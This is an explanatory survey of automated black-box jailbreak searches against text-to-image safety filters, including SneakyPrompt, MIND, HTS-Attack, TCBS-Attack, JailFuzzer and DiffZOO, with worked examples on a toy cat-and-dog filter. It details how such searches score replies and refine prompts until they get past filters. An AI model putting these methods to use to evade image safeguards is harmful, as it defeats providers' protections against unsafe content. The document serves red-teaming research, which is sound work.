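# Black-box jailbreak search against image generators, and what success-or-failure feedback costs it

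## How image generators block requests, and what an outsider can see

A text-to-image generator is a computer model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 brought these models to a wide public in 2022. By November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The models are trained on very large collections of captioned pictures. Unless someone cleans those collections first, the models learn to draw nudity, gore and much else that providers don't want to serve. Most providers therefore add safety filters, which check the prompt, the image, or both, and can block the request.

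A jailbreak attack tries to make an image generator produce a picture it is meant to block. Some attacks are automated searches by a program that has no access to the model's weights or the filter's rules. The program sends a prompt, checks the reply, changes the prompt and tries again. Each prompt and its reply make up one black-box query. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, argued that most of these searches reduce each reply to a single bit, success or failure. They argued that this makes the search inefficient and causes the prompt to lose its original meaning. Their system, MIND, uses graded feedback, which scores each reply or sorts it into one of several kinds of outcome, so the search can distinguish between failures. How much this could help a search depends on what a reply can contain, which in turn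 depends on how a filtered generator works.

### The path of one request

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates its attack on a hypothetical provider that bans pictures of cats and dogs, to avoid printing anything offensive. A user who types "a cat asleep on a sofa" is asking for a banned picture.

An image generator may filter the text prompt before it starts drawing. The crudest filter blocks any prompt containing a word on a banned list. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples to recognise unacceptable text, and some compare the prompt's meaning with a list of banned concepts. These filters make mistakes. *Latent Guard* (2024), which describes a filter that uses banned concepts, reports a score of 0.749 on a mixture of unsafe user prompts and harmless captions. The score is the chance that the filter rates a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than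 a random safe one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

A text encoder then converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Many generators use an encoder from CLIP, a model that gives a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings. Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder is public, so an outsider can run the same one. DALL·E 2's encoder was closed, so Yang and colleagues used a similar open one in SneakyPrompt. An open model that the searcher runs locally in place of the hidden one is called a surrogate model.

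The generator proper starts from random noise. At each of many steps it predicts how much of the current image $z$ is noise and subtracts a little of it. To make the picture follow the prompt $p$, it makes the prediction twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$:

$$\epsilon(z) + s\,[\epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z)]$$

This step offers a place to suppress a concept inside the model. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third prediction, made from a text $c$ that describes the unwanted content, and steered away from it:

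$$\epsilon(z) + s\,[\epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z) - \gamma], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z)]$$

The factor $\mu$ is zero wherever the prompt does not push the picture towards the unwanted concept, and the correction starts only after a few steps, so the picture keeps its general composition. If the unwanted concept is "cat", the user would probably get a sofa with a cushion on it instead of a cat. The user would not be told that a rule had been applied.

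Developers can also retrain the model until it has mostly lost the concept. The effect lasts, but *TEA* (2026), a paper on this kind of concept erasure, notes that retraining takes a lot of computing and can degrade images of unrelated subjects. Editing a few weights directly or steering the model as it generates an image takes less computing, but *TEA* describes both methods as still vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

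Finally, a filter may inspect the finished image. Some of these filters are plain image classifiers. Stable Diffusion's checker compares the image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts and withholds the image if it is too close to any of them. Providers need such a filter because an innocent prompt, which a word list would not catch, can produce an unsafe image. Schramowski and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 50 countries, with short prompts that named the country and did not mention nudity. A detector found nudity in 35% of the images on average, and in over 75% of those for Japan.

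Commercial services use these stages together. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from 2023, already lists changes to the model itself, refusals by ChatGPT, and classifiers on the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the safeguards in 2026, one release before the current Images 2.6. A language model first checks the request against policy and refuses requests it judges to be violations. A second model, which reads both text and images, checks everything that goes into the generator and can stop the job. This second model also checks the output before the user sees it.

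### Why the testing is automated

Developers attack their own systems to find weaknesses before others do, a practice known as red-teaming. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of outside experts for this to the launch of DALL·E 2 in 2022. People are good at thinking of new kinds of misuse, but a trick found by hand tends to work against only one filter. In SneakyPrompt, Yang and colleagues tested an earlier manual method, which passed Stable Diffusion's filter 23.51% of the time and never passed DALL·E 2's. A search program can run the same procedure against any number of filters and their later versions, and it produces comparable numbers.

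Academic researchers mostly have to work from outside because the large commercial systems are closed. Services commonly charge per query, and a long run of odd prompts from one account may attract attention. *SneakyPrompt* therefore lists using few queries as an objective of the search, along with getting past the filter and keeping the meaning.

### Two conditions for success

Getting past a filter is easy if the picture does not matter. "A sofa" will pass the cat filter every time. Yang and colleagues therefore define an adversarial prompt in SneakyPrompt by two conditions. Write $M(p)$ for the picture that the generator makes from prompt $p$, and $F(M,p)=1$ if the filter blocks it. Given a target prompt $p_t$ that the filter blocks, a prompt $p_a$ is adversarial if

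$$F(M,p_a)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad M(p_a) \text{ shows much the same thing as } M(p_t).$$

For the cat filter, a bypass means that the request goes through and the picture contains a cat. This counts as a bypass only if the filter would have blocked the original prompt.

The second condition is hard to check because the filter withholds $M(p_t)$. Searchers usually compare the returned picture with the text of the target prompt instead, using an image-text model such as CLIP, and require a similarity score above some threshold. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the objective in the same form. In the MIND paper, Yang and colleagues set a slightly stricter test. The picture must both contain prohibited content and match the original intent, so one that passes the service's filter because it is harmless fails.

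### What comes back

MIND sorts replies into five kinds. The table applies them to the cat-on-the-sofa example, and its last column shows whether a search with only success-or-failure feedback would record each reply as a success or a failure.

| Reply | What the service reveals | What the searcher can compute | One bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in words | The text of the refusal | Nothing about a picture, since there is none | Failure |
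| Black or blurred image | That it has withheld something | Very little | Failure |
| Sanitised image: a sofa with no cat | A picture, with no notice attached | No forbidden animal; weaker match with the target | Failure |
| Unsafe image off the subject: a dog in a garden | A picture | Forbidden animal present; poor match | Depends on the test |
| Success: a cat asleep on a sofa | A picture | Forbidden animal present; good match | Success |

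Every outcome other than a success is a failure mode. MIND's five kinds of outcome leave a small gap, although Yang and colleagues say they cover everything. None of the five fits a picture that the detector classifies as safe and CLIP scores as a good match.

The table separates what the service reveals, what the searcher can compute, and what the search algorithm uses, because confusing them leads to mistaken arguments about feedback. Depending on its design, the service may return a sentence, a picture, a blank, or perhaps an error notice. The searcher can usually compute more than the service reveals, because anyone who receives a picture can run a detector and CLIP on it locally without making another query. The search algorithm may use much less than either. In SneakyPrompt's search, every blocked query receives a penalty that grows as the search goes on, regardless of which filter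 blocked it or how close it came to passing. When a picture comes back, the reward is a graded score of its similarity to the target, so "binary" describes only the feedback from blocked queries.

An outsider also cannot always tell from a reply which filter blocked a request. MIND attributes a text refusal to a prompt filter and a black image to an image filter, which is correct only if the service reports its blocks that way. In the *Latent Guard* experiments, however, any prompt that the prompt filter blocked produced a blank image. Zhang and colleagues assume a service that returns the same "nothing" for a blocked prompt and a blocked image. The Images 2.5 card does not specify what message a user sees when a request is blocked at each stage.

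Sanitised images are even harder to interpret because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the user cannot tell whether a returned picture came from the ordinary model or from one that has suppressed something. A low similarity score only hints at suppression. If a cat is missing from the picture, the model may have unlearned cats, or the searcher may have altered the prompt so heavily that it no longer asks for one. The second case is semantic collapse, in which a prompt loses its original meaning as it is changed to pass the filter.

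Some published figures give an idea of how often each reply turns up. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images through the whole Images 2.5 system. With the model it calls Sunburst, 77.0% ended in a safe picture, 21.9% in a block, and 1.09% in an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The mixture changes a great deal with the subject:

| Subject of the prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
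|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |

About five in six failures on violent prompts come with a picture that a searcher could measure, compared with about one in ten on sexual prompts. Success-or-failure feedback therefore discards much more information on violent prompts. These figures come from a fixed set of prompts, and a search that revises its prompts after each reply could do better than 1.09%. OpenAI does not report how closely the safe pictures matched the request.

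### Measures, test prompts and detectors

The *bypass rate* is the share of prompts that pass the filter, whatever the image shows. SneakyPrompt (Yang et al.) defines it more strictly, as the number of prompts that pass and keep their meaning divided by the total number of queries. If a search sends ten prompts to the cat filter, four pass and one of those produces a cat, the bypass rate is 40% by the first definition and 10% by SneakyPrompt's.

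The *attack success rate* is the share of target prompts for which a detector judges a returned image unsafe. It counts targets, so a search that needs fifty attempts per target can score as well as one that needs two. Papers differ on whether the image must also match the target prompt's intent. The main figures for MIND include images that don't match. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues also require a CLIP similarity of at least 0.26, the threshold from SneakyPrompt.

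*CLIP similarity* measures how well an image matches a text. With $u$ for the embedding of the image and $v$ for that of the text, it is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but the averages for the eight attack variants in MIND's main comparison lie between 0.24 and 0.33. These averages cover only successful images, so an attack that succeeds on just a few easy targets can still have a good average.

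*Perplexity* measures how unnatural a prompt looks to a language model, which for MIND was GPT-2. For a prompt of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1,\dots,w_N$ it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

Ordinary sentences score low, and strings of invented words score very high. In the same comparison, the averages range from about 49 to over 10,000. Some papers also report the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, which measures how far one collection of images is from a reference collection.

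The *query count* is the number of black-box queries a search uses on one target prompt, and the *query budget* is the most it may use. An average query count over only successful searches leaves out those that used the whole budget without succeeding.

Many papers take their target prompts from I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 prompts by real users that Schramowski and colleagues compiled, with inappropriateness scores from three detectors. It was designed to test what an unguarded model draws, and it is an uneven test of filters. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) checked the prompts against Midjourney's filter of the time and found that it would have blocked 34% of them. The rest would have passed, so by SneakyPrompt's definition they were not targets for that filter. *PromptGuard* (2025), which tests a defence, dropped I2P's sexually explicit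 prompts for low quality and reported wrong labels elsewhere in the set. MIND, however, uses 95 I2P prompts with high nudity scores as its sexual prompts.

Most of the images are judged with one of two detectors, NudeNet or Q16. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, and in MIND, Yang and colleagues count an image as unsafe if NudeNet finds any of five kinds. MIND also uses a detector of this sort to guide its search, so the search can overfit to the detector that scores its results. Q16 estimates the probability that an image is inappropriate and is used for violent content. Yang and colleagues saw false alarms at the common cutoff of 0.5, so they raised it to 0.9. SneakyPrompt's harmless experiment uses as its filter a classifier that recognises ten kinds of animal.

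## How evolutionary and reinforcement-learning searches choose the next prompt

An evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate prompts and builds new ones from the best. A reinforcement-learning search trains a small model to propose prompts and adjusts it after every reply from the image generator. Zeroth-order searches such as DiffZOO and PLA use queries to estimate a direction in which to change the prompt. All of these methods turn replies into numbers, and the argument about coarse feedback is about how much a program can learn from those numbers when an attempt fails.

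### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary algorithms take their vocabulary from biology. Against the cat-and-dog filter, the loop would run like this:

1. *Start.* The program writes a population of candidate prompts, usually variations on the target prompt.
2. *Scoring.* It sends the candidates to the image generator and computes a score for each from the reply. The usual name for this score is fitness.
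3. *Selection.* It keeps candidates with high scores and drops the others. One common method is a tournament, which draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one. Some algorithms also carry the best few over unchanged, so that bad luck cannot remove them.
4. *Recombination.* It joins parts of two surviving candidates. If one has a useful change near the start and the other has one near the end, their offspring may have both.
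5. *Mutation.* It makes small random changes, which bring in wording that no candidate had before.
6. *Repetition.* It goes back to scoring, and stops when a candidate succeeds or the query budget runs out.

MIND, a recent evolutionary search by Yang and colleagues, uses a language model to mutate prompts. In their experiments, they ran a population of five for ten rounds and kept the best two candidates each round.

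In the plain version of this loop, recombination and mutation don't depend on the replies, so only selection directs the search. Selection by rank or tournament uses only the order of the scores. On a plateau, a region where all prompts get the same score, there is no order to use.

Antipov and Doerr (2018), in *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateaus*, calculated what a plateau costs in a simplified setting. The search has to find the string made up of $n$ ones among all strings of $n$ zeros and ones. A string's score is the number of ones in it, except that all strings with between 1 and $k$ zeros share the second-best score. The algorithm keeps one string at a time, flips some positions at random and accepts the result if it scores at least as well. On the plateau it accepts every move that stays on the plateau, so it performs "an unguided random walk". For a fixed $k$ of at least 2 and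 a large $n$, the expected number of evaluations is about

$$\frac{n^k}{k!\,P},$$

where $P$ is the chance that one mutation flips between 1 and $k$ positions. This is roughly the number of strings on the plateau multiplied by the average wait for such a mutation.

With $n=100$, $k=3$ and one flip per step, the formula gives about 167,000 evaluations. If the score kept rising all the way, the same algorithm would need about 183 evaluations to correct the last three positions ($100/3+100/2+100/1$).

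Antipov and Doerr also found that the choice of mutation operator makes little difference on the plateau, because it affects the result only through $P$. Better random mutations therefore cannot make up for a missing score. However, their theorem covers only mutations that treat every position alike, which excludes a language model that can guess which words are risky. Their problem also has a single solution, while many different prompts may get past an image filter. Real searches could be much quicker than the formula suggests, but they still lack guidance whenever their scores are flat.

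### What SneakyPrompt rewards

In the MIND paper, Yang and colleagues describe SneakyPrompt as "evolutionary mutation with binary signals". This is misleading on both counts. SneakyPrompt has no population and recombines nothing, and its feedback is binary only some of the time. (Their experiments section groups it with optimisation-based methods, which is closer.)

SneakyPrompt first uses a local word list and text classifier to find the words in the target prompt that seem most likely to trigger a text filter. A policy network then chooses replacements for those words, piece by piece. The network is an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes sequences. It assigns a probability to every option for each piece, and the program draws one at random using those probabilities.

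The program sends the finished prompt to the image generator and converts the reply into a reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}\text{CLIP similarity between the image and the target prompt} & \text{if the prompt passes}\\[4pt] -\dfrac{q}{10\,Q} & \text{if the filter blocks it}\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the current round and $Q$ is the maximum number of rounds, which is 60 in the default version. Yang and colleagues rescale the similarity to lie between 0 and 1.

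The feedback is thus graded only for prompts that pass. Each blocked prompt receives a penalty that depends only on the round number, growing from about −0.002 in round 1 to −0.1 in round 60.

The program then updates the policy to reduce the loss

$$-r\,\ln P,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the policy gave to the choices it made. A positive reward makes those choices more likely next time, and a penalty makes them less likely. Every pass with a positive similarity therefore strengthens the choices behind it, even if the picture misses the subject. An empty sofa with a similarity of 0.2 would still count in a prompt's favour, though less than a sofa with a cat on it.

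After several blocks in a row, SneakyPrompt also lets the policy replace one more word and restarts the search. Repeated failures suggest that the program has been changing the wrong words or too few of them, which a single failure could not show. Other rules end the search early, for example when the program would have to replace too large a share of the prompt.

Yang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because simpler searches need too many queries. If each replacement word consists of $s$ pieces from a vocabulary of $b$, trying every combination takes about $b^s$ queries per word, while choosing the best piece at each step takes about $b \times s$. With a vocabulary of 1,000 and three pieces per word, the first search needs about a billion queries per word and the second about 3,000. The default version of their reinforcement-learning search allows only 60 rounds.

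SneakyPrompt also has an alternative reward that relies more on local computation. The program uses its own text encoder to compare the embeddings of the altered prompt and the target prompt, and sends the altered prompt only if they are similar enough. The search ends if the prompt passes the filter; otherwise, the program adds a penalty and tries again. According to Yang and colleagues, this saves queries but lowers the image quality and the bypass rate. The phrase "binary signals" fits this variant better, since the search uses only one piece of information from the service, whether the prompt passed.

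### Four candidates against the cat-and-dog filter

Suppose the target prompt is "a cat asleep on a sofa", and the filter blocks any picture it estimates has a probability above 0.5 of containing a cat or a dog. In round 30 of 60, an evolutionary search using SneakyPrompt's reward has four candidates, A to D. The filter's estimates below are invented, and the search has no access to them.

| Candidate | Filter's hidden estimate | Reply | Reward |
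|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | Blocked | −0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | Blocked | −0.05 |
| C | 0.71 | Blocked | −0.05 |
| D | 0.52 | Blocked | −0.05 |

D is very close to passing, and a small change might be enough. A search that keeps two candidates would keep C and D if it had access to the estimates. With four equal rewards, it has to choose at random among six possible pairs. Only three of them include D, so the search discards its best candidate half the time.

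SneakyPrompt sends one prompt at a time and has no population to select from, but its policy has the same problem. In a toy policy with one adjustable weight per candidate and a learning rate of 0.1, candidates A, B, C and D each start with a 25% chance of being chosen. If the policy sends A and the filter blocks it, A's probability falls to about 24.9%, and the lost share goes equally to B, C and D, with no preference for D. If the policy tries all four in turn and receives the same penalty each time, the four updates almost cancel out.

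The cancellation holds for any policy, on average, as long as every prompt it might send gets the same reward. With $P(i)$ for the probability of prompt $i$, the average update is proportional to

$$\sum_i P(i)\,(-0.05)\,\nabla \ln P(i) \;=\; -0.05\;\nabla \sum_i P(i) \;=\; 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The updates shift the policy around at random, much like the random walk on Antipov and Doerr's plateau. Since SneakyPrompt's penalty grows every round, the four penalties would really be about −0.050, −0.052, −0.053 and −0.055. The last candidate would lose slightly more than the first, but only because it came later.

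Suppose that in round 31 the evolutionary search changes D slightly and the new version passes. The service returns a picture of a cat on a rug, and its similarity of 0.24 becomes the new version's reward. Any candidate blocked in that round gets about −0.052. Selection will keep the new version and build on it. In the toy policy, a pass with this reward would raise a candidate's probability from 25% to about 25.5%, roughly five times the change caused by a block.

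In round 32 the search tries four variations on the version that passed:

| Candidate | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | A dog on a rug | 0.21 |
| D2 | A cat on a rug | 0.24 |
| D3 | A cat asleep on a sofa | 0.29 |
| D4 | Blocked | −0.053 |

The search can now rank three of the four by how well they match the target. D3 scores above SneakyPrompt's threshold of 0.26, so the search can stop. But the reward still doesn't measure by how much D3 passed the filter or D4 failed it.

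The rarer passes are, the longer the search typically goes without a graded reward. If 20% of new candidates pass, the first graded reward takes five queries on average. If only 1% pass, and the search learns nothing from the blocks, it has about a 45% chance of getting at least one pass in 60 queries.

### HTS-Attack ranks blocked prompts by meaning

A search can avoid ties among blocked candidates by scoring something other than the reply. Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024) do this with an evolutionary search in *HTS-Attack*. They argue that SneakyPrompt tends to get stuck in local optima (prompts that no small change improves) and that recombining several good candidates reduces this risk.

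HTS-Attack first replaces the words in the target prompt that local tools flag as sensitive. It then creates candidates by changing one position at random. Before querying the image generator, it drops candidates whose text embeddings are too far from the target's. It queries the generator with the rest, ranks them, recombines and mutates the best, and applies the text comparison again. A new candidate replaces the current best prompt if it scores higher.

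The ranking puts every candidate that returned a picture above every candidate that did not. Within each group it uses a different score. With $u$ for the embedding of the returned picture, $v_t$ for that of the target text, $v_p$ for that of the candidate's text, and $c_1,\dots,c_K$ for those of $K$ reference pictures, the scores are

$$S_{\text{passed}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\cos(u,c_j)+\cos(u,v_t), \qquad S_{\text{blocked}}=\cos(v_p,v_t).$$

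The searcher generates the reference pictures by running an unfiltered copy of Stable Diffusion locally on the target prompt, and uses them in place of the picture that the filter withholds. Gao and colleagues added them because image-text similarity varies little between candidates.

The score for blocked candidates breaks the tie between A, B, C and D, but it measures closeness in meaning to the target prompt, which may have little to do with closeness to passing. The two could even conflict, because the target prompt has a text similarity of 1 and the filter blocks it. If the four candidates had text similarities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.82, HTS-Attack would rank A and B first, although they are the furthest from passing. This ranking would preserve the meaning but move the search back towards a prompt known to fail.

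That is an extreme case, since two prompts with similar meanings can still get very different scores from a filter. The experiments in HTS-Attack do not show how often ranking the blocked candidates helps, because Gao and colleagues removed the whole token search at once rather than testing the ranking separately.

The local text comparison is also meant to save queries. HTS-Attack mutates each of its four best candidates 100 times, but its query limit is 50, so it has to discard most of the results without sending them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, found that on their own prompts the comparison removed few weak candidates and the program took too long to run, so they kept only the 12 candidates closest to the target in each round.

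### TCBS-Attack searches near the filters' boundaries

Liu and colleagues propose a different evolutionary search, TCBS-Attack, which is meant to measure how far a blocked candidate is from passing. They treat the task as a constrained optimisation problem, seeking the prompt whose picture is most similar to the target while passing both the text filter and the image filter. Each filter has a decision boundary, the line between what it accepts and rejects. A blocked candidate close to that line may need only a small change to pass.

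For the image filter, they use Stable Diffusion's own checker. With $s_i$ for the picture's similarity to number $i$ of its 17 forbidden concepts and $t_i$ for that concept's threshold, the violation score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{17}\max(s_i-t_i,\,0).$$

The score is zero if the picture passes and grows as the picture goes further over the thresholds. A similar score for the cat-and-dog filter, with its single threshold of 0.5, would be 0.47 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.21 for C and 0.02 for D. The candidates are no longer tied, and their order now reflects how close each is to passing.

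TCBS-Attack uses this score to decide which failures to change again and to choose the next population. In each round it makes a new version of every candidate. It changes a candidate a second time if the picture was blocked but had a small violation and a similarity to the target close to the best found so far. It then chooses the next population by tournament from the old and new candidates. A candidate that passes the image filter beats one that does not. If both pass or both fail, the text filter's verdict decides. If they are still tied, the more similar picture wins when both passed the image filter, and the smaller violation wins when both failed it.

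The text filter returns only a yes or no, so there is no comparable score for rejected text. Liu and colleagues reason that because each change is small, a prompt rejected just after a change to an acceptable one must be near the boundary. But their rule makes a second change to every prompt the text filter rejects, without checking whether the previous version passed, so it treats prompts near the boundary the same as those far from it.

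More seriously, a hidden service would not provide the violation score. If it returns a black image, the searcher has no picture to measure. Liu and colleagues could calculate the score because they ran an open checker themselves. Their tournament also seems to need image scores for prompts that fail the text filter, but a service that rejects those prompts before generation would never produce the images.

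An outsider could use a surrogate filter instead. Liu and colleagues say that adapting the method to another system mostly means choosing the corresponding checkers and adding them as constraints. The search would then follow the surrogate's boundary, which might differ from the real one. For their experiments on other models, they reused prompts already found on the local system. TCBS-Attack is therefore good evidence about searching with a graded filter score, but it does not show how much of that score an outsider could recover from a service's replies.

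### JailFuzzer screens candidates before sending them

JailFuzzer builds its graded score from past successes and failures. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) bases JailFuzzer on fuzz testing, which finds software faults by feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs. A fuzzer has a pool of starting inputs, a mutation engine that alters them, and an oracle that judges the results. In JailFuzzer, two agents serve as the mutation engine and the oracle, and each is a language model with a memory and tools.

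The mutation agent can read both text and pictures. It compares the returned picture with the prompt that produced it to judge whether the filter intervened. If so, it writes several new versions of the prompt intended to pass the filter. If the picture seems genuine, the program computes its CLIP similarity with the target prompt. The search ends if the similarity is at least 0.26. Otherwise, the agent writes new versions intended to restore the meaning.

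The oracle agent then scores the new versions, and only the highest-scoring one goes to the image generator. If the safety filter blocked the previous prompt, the agent imitates the filter, using past prompts that passed or were blocked as examples. If the previous prompt passed but the image missed the subject, the agent judges how well each new version keeps the meaning of the target.

By imitating the filter, JailFuzzer can rank prompts that the service has never seen. Each past reply showed only whether a prompt passed, but many replies together can suggest which features the filter reacts to. If the memory contains several prompts like A that failed and a few like D that passed, the oracle may be able to score D higher. The search can therefore select prompts using a graded score, even though the service still gives one bit of feedback about each block.

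The score is a language model's guess, and it may be poor at first because the memory starts empty and the model can rely only on what it already knows about safety filters. JailFuzzer allows for this by making repeated passes through a whole set of target prompts. Each target gets up to four queries in the first pass, and those that fail get up to ten more in each later pass. With a maximum of six passes, the budget is 54 queries per target. Each new pass keeps the memory but starts from the original prompt, so a bad series of changes does not carry over.

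Comparing JailFuzzer with SneakyPrompt does not isolate the effect of feedback, because this shared memory lets JailFuzzer use what it learned from one target on the next, while SneakyPrompt starts each search afresh. JailFuzzer's language models can also write sensible alternatives from the beginning.

### The signals compared

In the MIND paper, Yang and colleagues list JailFuzzer and SneakyPrompt among the methods that rely on coarse feedback. This is only partly right for JailFuzzer, which responds differently to a block and to an image that misses the subject. Unlike MIND, however, JailFuzzer, SneakyPrompt and HTS-Attack respond the same way to a refused prompt and a withheld image. TCBS-Attack can tell the two apart only because it has access to the individual filters.

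| Method | What the service returns | What the searcher computes | What selection uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, default | A picture or a block | CLIP similarity between the picture and the target text | Before a pass: a penalty set by the round number. After: the similarity |
| SneakyPrompt, local variant | A picture or a block | Similarity between the altered and target texts, before querying | The local similarity, and whether the prompt passed |
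| HTS-Attack | A picture or a block | Text similarity; similarity of the picture to the target text and to local reference pictures | Passes ranked above blocks; passes ordered by picture, blocks by text |
| TCBS-Attack | In the main tests, separate access to an open text filter and an open image filter | Violation score for the image filter; similarity of the picture to the target | The image filter's result, then the text filter's verdict, then similarity or violation |
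| JailFuzzer | A picture or a block | A judgement of whether the filter intervened; CLIP similarity; an imitation of the filter based on past replies | The oracle's score for passing after a block, or for meaning after an off-subject picture |

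## How zeroth-order methods estimate a direction from queries alone

A program with access to an image generator's internal calculations could compute the gradient, which lists how each small change to the input would affect the score. Developers train most AI models by following gradients step by step. A service that hides its calculations does not provide a gradient, so zeroth-order optimisation estimates it by scoring two nearby inputs and comparing the results. The name comes from mathematics, where a function's values are called zeroth-order information and its slopes first-order information. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) traces the two-point version to work on regression in the 1950s.

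### Two scores give a slope

Let $L$ be a loss, a score that the program tries to make as small as possible. If $z$ is an adjustable number and $d$ is a small step, the two-point estimate of the slope at $z$ is

$$\frac{L(z+d)-L(z-d)}{2d}.$$

For $L(z)=z^4$ at $z=1$, calculus gives a slope of exactly 4. With $d=0.1$, the two scores are $1.1^4=1.4641$ and $0.9^4=0.6561$, so the estimate is $0.8080/0.2=4.04$. The slope is positive, so the program should lower $z$. If it subtracts a tenth of the estimate, $z$ becomes 0.596 and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.13. The program then repeats the procedure from the new point.

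A single score can also give an estimate, but a much worse one. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) describes a version that takes one step in a random direction and divides the resulting score by the step. In the example, this gives 14.6 for a step up and −6.6 for a step down. The average is again 4.04, but either number alone is far off. Using two scores works better because subtracting one from the other cancels whatever they have in common.

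Most searches adjust many numbers at once. Measuring each slope separately takes two queries per number, so 500 numbers need 1,000 queries for a single update. Another method needs only two queries because it moves all the numbers together in a random direction and uses the same two scores to estimate every slope. Suppose there are two numbers with true slopes of 4 and 0. Moving both up gives an estimate of (4, 4), and moving the first up and the second down gives (4, −4). The average, (4, 0), is correct, but each estimate wrongly gives the second number a slope as steep as the first. The variance of such estimates grows in proportion to how many numbers the program adjusts, according to the *Primer*. Averaging over several random directions reduces the variance but takes more queries.

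### DiffZOO adjusts probabilities instead of words

Words can't be changed by small amounts as numbers can, so *DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the probabilities of replacing words instead. For each word in the prompt, it stores the probability of replacing that word and a set of weights for the possible replacements suggested by a local language model.

Suppose the prompt is "a cat asleep on a sofa" and the developers have tried to remove the concept of cats from the generator. If the probability of replacing "sofa" is 0.3, and the candidates "couch" and "bench" have weights of 3 and 1, then 70% of the sampled prompts will keep "sofa", 22.5% will have "couch" and 7.5% will have "bench". The program can change these probabilities by any small amount, and every prompt it sends will still consist of whole words.

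The program samples a batch of prompts, sends them to the generator and stops if one succeeds. Otherwise it estimates how the loss depends on the probabilities, adjusts them and samples another batch. In the reported experiments, it stopped after five adjustments if no prompt had succeeded.

The loss comes from a detector that the searcher runs on the returned picture. If the detector gives a probability $p$ that the picture contains forbidden content (here a cat or a dog), the loss is the distance between its output and a certain "yes":

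$$L=\lVert (p,\,1-p)-(1,\,0)\rVert_2=\sqrt{2}\,(1-p).$$

A picture with $p=0.2$ has a loss of 1.13, and one with $p=0.6$ has a loss of 0.57, so the loss shows which came closer even if both attempts fail. This is graded feedback, although in the MIND paper, Yang and colleagues list DiffZOO among the methods that "rely on coarse feedback". Their description is fairer in two other respects, because DiffZOO has no separate responses for different failure modes and its loss does not measure whether the picture matches the original prompt. For example, a dog in a garden could score as well as a cat on a sofa.

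Dang and colleagues present DiffZOO as a stricter black-box attack than earlier ones, several of which use CLIP's text encoder. That encoder is often part of the generator under attack, so those attacks depend on some knowledge of the system. DiffZOO does not need CLIP's encoder, but it still relies on a local language model and a local detector.

### Random rewording does most of the work

Every batch in DiffZOO is a set of random rewordings, some of which might succeed without the estimated slopes. Dang and colleagues tested this with DiffZOO-Lite, a simpler version that skips the slope estimates and draws new random probabilities before each batch. It produces as many candidate prompts as the full version.

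The table averages their results. The six defended models are versions of Stable Diffusion that suppress or have unlearned a concept. An attempt counts as a success if a detector finds unsafe content in the picture, whether or not the picture matches the prompt.

| Test | Unaltered prompts | DiffZOO-Lite | DiffZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, six defended models | 21.3% | 49.8% | 58.3% |
| Violence, six defended models | 5.7% | 80.1% | 93.3% |
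| Nudity, three of them with an image filter added | 6.7% | 39.3% | 48.0% |
| Violence, three of them with an image filter added | 4.0% | 64.3% | 78.0% |
| Nudity, open versions of two commercial systems | Not reported | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Violence, open versions of two commercial systems | Not reported | 92.5% | 77.5% |

The full DiffZOO did better than DiffZOO-Lite on all six defended models in both categories, so something it adds probably helps. But random rewording alone accounts for 28.5 of the 37 points gained over the unaltered prompts on nudity, and about 74 of the 88 on violence. The paper's abstract claims an 8.5% lead over previous work, but that figure is the gap between DiffZOO and DiffZOO-Lite on nudity.

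On the open versions of the commercial systems, DiffZOO-Lite outperformed DiffZOO in three of the four tests. Each test used only 20 prompts, so a single prompt changes the success rate by five percentage points. Across all four tests, DiffZOO-Lite succeeded in 63 of 80 attempts and DiffZOO in 55. This is too little evidence to show that DiffZOO's slope estimates do harm, but they did not clearly help in these tests.

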